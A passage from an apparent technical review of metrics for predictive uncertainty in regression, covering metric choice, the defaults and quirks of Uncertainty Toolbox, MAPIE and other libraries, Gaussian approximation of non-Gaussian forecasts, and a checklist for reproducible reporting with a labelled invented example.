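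This can happen without dishonesty. A group that develops a recalibration method will naturally evaluate it with a calibration error, since that is what the method reduces, and a group that trains with the CRPS will report the CRPS. In the blood pressure study, an author could have presented either the ResNet with dropout as the best model by CRPS or the recalibrated AlexNet as the best by ENCE, using correct numbers in both cases.

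Chung and colleagues, like Wibbeke and colleagues, recommend reporting several metrics together. That makes selective reporting easier to notice, but readers must still decide what to do when the metrics disagree, and authors can still put the most flattering one in the abstract. It is safer to name the deciding metric before running the comparison and to choose it for the intended use. A planner who will use the whole distribution could choose the CRPS, and an engineer who will see only 95% intervals could choose the interval score at that level. The calibration curve, the ENCE and the plot of errors against uncertainty can then help explain why a model did worse and whether recalibration would fix it.

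## Software toolkits and reporting

Many of the differences between papers come from differences in code. Using shared code removes some of them, and several open-source libraries now compute the metrics described in earlier sections. But each library has its own defaults, so two groups that accept the defaults of different libraries can still publish results that differ by a factor of two.

### What Uncertainty Toolbox computes

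Uncertainty Toolbox has a function that takes the predicted means, predicted standard deviations and outcomes, and returns 15 metrics. Chung and colleagues sort these into five groups: three average calibration errors, two calibration errors for random subgroups, sharpness, four proper scores, and five measures of accuracy such as the RMSE. According to Uncertainty Toolbox's *metrics module*, the function uses 100 levels for calibration and 99 for the scores that need them, and it averages scores over the test points unless the user asks for a sum.

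The library's default calibration error doesn't match the formula in its own paper. Chung and colleagues define the error with quantiles, but by default the code compares the coverage of central intervals with their nominal levels. When the PIT values are spread symmetrically around 0.5, as they are for an unbiased Gaussian forecast with the wrong spread, the library reports exactly twice the value that the paper's formula gives.

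The function that returns all the metrics at once has no setting for the quantile version, so users who want it have to call the calibration functions one by one.

Some of the library's 15 metrics are close to each other. In its example of an overconfident model, the mean absolute calibration error is 0.19429 and the miscalibration area is 0.19625, which is 100/99 times as large. This ratio fits 100 levels spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The gap between expected and observed proportions is always zero at 0 and 1, so the average divides the sum of the gaps by 100, while the area divides it by the 99 steps between levels.

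Uncertainty Toolbox's `metrics_scoring_rule` module averages the pinball loss over quantile levels from 1% to 99% without doubling the result, so its value is about half the CRPS (0.215 against 0.427 for one network in the library's case study). Its interval score is an average over 99 nominal levels from 1% to 99%. For a correct Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C, that average is about 5.5 °C, while the ordinary interval score at the 90% level is 8.3 °C. Both values are correct, and a paper would report either one as "interval score".

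The library's 15 metrics do not include interval coverage or width at a specific level. Users must call a separate function in the library to compute coverage.

Chung and colleagues released the latest version, 0.1.1, in January 2023. Uncertainty Toolbox's *Issues* page includes a July 2021 request for one of the missing features, support for quantile predictions. That request was still open in late 2024, as were requests for the ENCE and for a choice between intervals and quantiles in the main function, according to ecosyste.ms' *uncertainty-toolbox/uncertainty-toolbox issues and pull requests*.

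### Forecasts that aren't Gaussian

The library accepts only a mean and a standard deviation, so anyone with a skewed or two-peaked forecast has to replace it with a Gaussian first. The library then scores the Gaussian, which may be a much worse forecast than the original.

Two example forecasts are exactly right. The first is for a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The second is for the noon temperature in a coastal town, which is equally likely to be near 12 °C with a sea breeze or near 24 °C without one, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in each case. Gaussian versions of these forecasts keep the correct mean and standard deviation, which are both 1 hour for the waiting time, and 18 °C and 6.1 °C for the temperature.

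| Measure | Waiting time, true forecast | Waiting time, Gaussian version | Temperature, true forecast | Temperature, Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 50% | 53% | 50% | 3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| CRPS | 0.500 h | 0.526 h | 3.28 °C | 3.65 °C |
| Log score | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.11 | 3.22 |

The Gaussian version of the waiting time gives a 16% probability to negative times, and 63% of outcomes fall below its median. The Gaussian version of the temperature forecast is more distorted. Its 50% interval runs from 13.9 to 22.1 °C, where the temperature almost never falls, and its default calibration error is about 0.22. Although the model's original forecast was correct, this error is larger than the 0.20 of a Gaussian forecaster who states half the true spread.

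The reduction therefore favours models that were already Gaussian. A benchmark that runs mixture networks and Gaussian networks through the same function may show no benefit from mixtures because the function discards the information they add. Other software makes the same assumption less visibly. For example, climpred, a library for climate forecasts that consist of many simulations, treats each forecast as Gaussian by default when it computes a CRPS skill score.

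Models that output only an interval have a similar problem, because converting the interval's width to a standard deviation also requires assuming the shape of the distribution. Pernot recommends testing the coverage of these models directly. He also warns that when a full distribution fails a coverage test, the cause may be the choice of distribution, its estimated parameters or both. For models that output samples, he considers intervals unreliable with fewer than several hundred samples, and even the standard deviation very uncertain with fewer than ten.

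### Other libraries

Other packages support non-Gaussian forecasts. In R, the scoringRules package by Jordan and colleagues has exact scoring formulas for many distributions and can also score samples, while scoringutils sets its default metrics according to the type of forecast. In Python, skpro supports many non-Gaussian distributions and mixtures, and DeepTab's metrics take the parameters of whatever distribution the model predicts.

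Other libraries focus on intervals or binned errors. MAPIE, from scikit-learn-contrib, and the R package pintervals (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) build and evaluate conformal intervals. netcal covers the variance-based errors that Uncertainty Toolbox lacks. Lightning UQ Box trains neural networks that estimate uncertainty, and its *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty* lists nearly the same metrics as Uncertainty Toolbox. Two smaller Python libraries, uqregressors and molax, show how much even basic conventions vary.

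| Library | Input | Regression metrics | Defaults and points to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Toolbox 0.1.1 | Mean and standard deviation | Calibration errors, sharpness, log score, CRPS, pinball loss, interval score | 100 levels, central intervals; scores over 99 levels |
| scikit-learn-contrib's MAPIE | Lower and upper bounds | Coverage, width, interval score, CWC, tests of conditional coverage | User sets the nominal level; 3 groups for size-stratified coverage |
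| netcal | Predictive distributions, including multivariate ones for quantile errors | Pinball loss, log score, quantile errors, ENCE, UCE, coverage, width | No CRPS in its list |
| Lightning UQ Box | Gaussian or quantile predictions | Calibration errors, sharpness, log score, CRPS, pinball loss, interval score | Documentation prints the CRPS with its sign reversed |
| scoringRules | Distribution parameters or samples | CRPS, log score | The log score of samples needs a density estimate |
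| scoringutils | Samples, quantiles and other types | CRPS, log score, weighted interval score | Metrics depend on forecast type; no log score for whole-number forecasts |
| Randahl and colleagues' pintervals 0.9.2 | Point predictions and calibration data | Coverage | Bootstrap intervals at the 90% level from 1,000 samples |
| uqregressors | Mean, lower and upper bounds | A set of standard metrics in one call | 10 bins |
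| molax | Mean and variance | Calibration curve, sharpness | 10 levels |

Mixing up the input conventions in the second column can give the wrong coverage without raising an error. Suppose a correct forecast has a standard deviation of 2 °C and a user passes that 2 to molax, which expects a variance. The function then uses a standard deviation of 1.41 °C, and the 90% intervals appear to cover only 76% of outcomes. Conversely, passing the variance of 4 to Uncertainty Toolbox gives a coverage of 99.9%. In either case, the user would probably blame the model.

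A library's documentation can misstate what its code computes. MAPIE's page of definitions contains several misprinted formulas, described in the previous sections, but the library's source code has none of these errors. The code divides interval width by the range of the test outcomes before computing CWC, applies the interval score's penalty only to misses, returns the coverage of each width group separately instead of a sum, and scales the HSIC for the number of test points.

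The code's comments also describe the CWC parameter η backwards. A large η makes correct coverage matter more, but the comments describe it as favoring narrow intervals. With a target of 90% and a coverage of 80%, the formula multiplies the score by 0.74 when η is 30 and by 0.05 when η is 300. The comments also suggest a negative η for users who want high coverage. Higher scores are better in this version, and with η = −30 the formula would multiply the score by 121 for intervals that cover only 50% of outcomes.

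MAPIE's HSIC function measures whether interval width and coverage are related. By default, it compares widths on a scale of one unit of the target. If house prices are in euros, widths differ by thousands, so every interval counts as unlike every other. If prices are in millions of euros, all the widths count as nearly identical and the result is close to zero. Users have to set the scale themselves or standardise the target first.

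The function for worst-slab coverage finds the slab and measures its coverage on the same points, so it has the downward bias described earlier. The functions for coverage, width and the interval score reject infinite bounds. Users of conformal methods that sometimes return infinite intervals must therefore remove them, and should report how many they removed.

The version of the documentation also matters. MAPIE's *Theoretical Description*, from an older edition, gives a formula for the interval score that averages the widths but sums the penalties. In the five-day example from the section on coverage, the two models score 8 and 12 with the correct formula but would score 16 and 44 with this one. With 1,000 test points, this formula would make the penalties 1,000 times too large.

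### What shared code can't settle

If two groups run the same version of a function with the same settings, they use the same formula, sign and levels. This prevents factor-of-two errors and sums reported as means. Readers can also look up what the function did instead of guessing.

Papers that use the same code can still differ in their test points, whether they scale the target, how they tune the competing models, and which of the 15 metrics they report in the abstract. Libraries also have different defaults, so "we used standard software" is of little use without a name and version number.

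A mistake in a shared library reaches all its users, and a second implementation is an easy way to check for one. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide that covers regression as well as classification, recomputed its results with scikit-learn 1.9.1, SciPy 1.17.1 and other libraries. It counts a check as independent only if another library or separately written code produced the value, because repeating the same arithmetic would repeat any mistake in it. It also generated all its tables from one results file, so nobody typed a number by hand.

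### A report that others can compare with

Most of what another group needs fits in one table and one data file.

- **Data and split.** Name the dataset and its version, the number of points for training, calibration and testing, and how the authors divided them.
- **Software.** Give the library, its version and every setting that affects the result, including the levels and whether the calibration error uses quantiles or intervals.
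- **Units.** State the units of the target and whether the scores use the original or a scaled version.
- **Coverage with its sampling error.** Give the number of hits as well as the percentage.
- **Width at that coverage.** Put the two side by side for each model, and name the divisor if the width is normalised.
- **A proper score with a baseline.** Score both models on the same test points and report the difference with its standard error.
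- **A group-wise check.** Choose the groups before seeing the results, base them on the inputs, and give the number of points in each.
- **Predictions for every test point.** Release the outcome, the prediction and the group label.

The turnout example by Randahl and colleagues shows why the list includes a group-wise check. They made 90% intervals for voter turnout and tested them on about 1,550 US counties. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.9% of outcomes overall, but 95.0% in the Midwest and 86.7% in the West. Calibrating each region separately reduced the average regional gap from 3.6 percentage points to 1.0.

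The same example shows that relying on one split can be misleading. Over 1,000 random splits, the average gap after regional calibration was 2.2 points, so the published split was a lucky one. Average coverage in each region was between 89.0% and 89.8%, so most of the 2.2 points is noise, which any absolute gap picks up on a finite test set. The gap for ordinary conformal intervals was 4.0 points, so regional calibration still helps, but by less than the single split suggests.

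Here is a filled-in report for a model that predicts house prices. **All the results in it are invented.** The baseline is a linear regression that predicts the same standard deviation for every sale.

| Item | New model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7,000 sales, random split: 6,000 training, 1,000 test | same |
| Software | Uncertainty Toolbox 0.1.1 | same |
| Units | thousands of euros, not scaled | same |
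| Recalibration | none | none |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 88.1% (881 of 1,000), standard error 1.0 | 90.2% (902 of 1,000), standard error 0.9 |
| Mean width of 90% intervals | 97 | 156 |
| CRPS (deciding score) | 18.1 | 26.1 |
| Difference in CRPS | −8.0, standard error 0.7 | |
| Calibration error, quantile version, 100 levels (a perfect model averages 0.010) | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Coverage for 600 flats | 90.0% | 98.5% |
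| Coverage for 400 houses | 85.3% | 77.8% |
| Predictions | file with sale number, type, price, mean and standard deviation | same file |

The baseline's intervals are 60% wider than the new model's, and it reaches 90% overall coverage by covering too many flats and too few houses, so overall coverage alone would make it look like the better model. The two-point difference in coverage between the models explains only a small part of the difference in width. The new model is better on the deciding score by more than ten standard errors, but its coverage for houses is about three standard errors below 90% and should be fixed.

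The file of predictions is the most useful item, because it lets readers recompute everything else. Another group can apply a different metric, fix a mistake, or compare a new model with the old one point by point. In classification, for example, *Calibration in Context* (2026) reanalysed raw predictions that another team had released with a 2022 paper, without having to retrain any models.

Files of test-set predictions are small. A Gaussian forecast needs two numbers per test point. A forecast of any other shape can be stored as 99 quantiles, which for 10,000 test points is about a million numbers, or 8 megabytes. When data such as medical records can't be released, authors can often still publish each point's PIT value and score, which are enough to redraw the calibration curve and compare two models on the same points.

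### One score or many

Chung and colleagues argue for reporting many metrics and regard it as an open question whether a single best metric exists. The house price example supports them on one point, that a single score can miss a fault that matters. Correcting the new model's spread for houses would raise their coverage from 85% to 90% but lower the overall CRPS by only about 0.04, or 0.2%, so the CRPS alone would not reveal the fault.

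A long list of metrics, however, gives authors more chances to find a favourable one, as the previous section showed. It also looks like more evidence than it is. A model that wins on the toolbox's CRPS, pinball loss, mean absolute calibration error and miscalibration area has won on only two distinct metrics.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns diagnosing models and the other concerns ranking them. Researchers who decide in advance which proper score will rank the models can report many other metrics without harm, since those metrics can't change the ranking.

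Readers usually can't verify that authors chose the score in advance. Benchmark organisers can solve this by naming the score in the rules, and authors can publish their evaluation script before they run it on the test set. If neither happens, a reader who distrusts the choice can compute another score from the released predictions.
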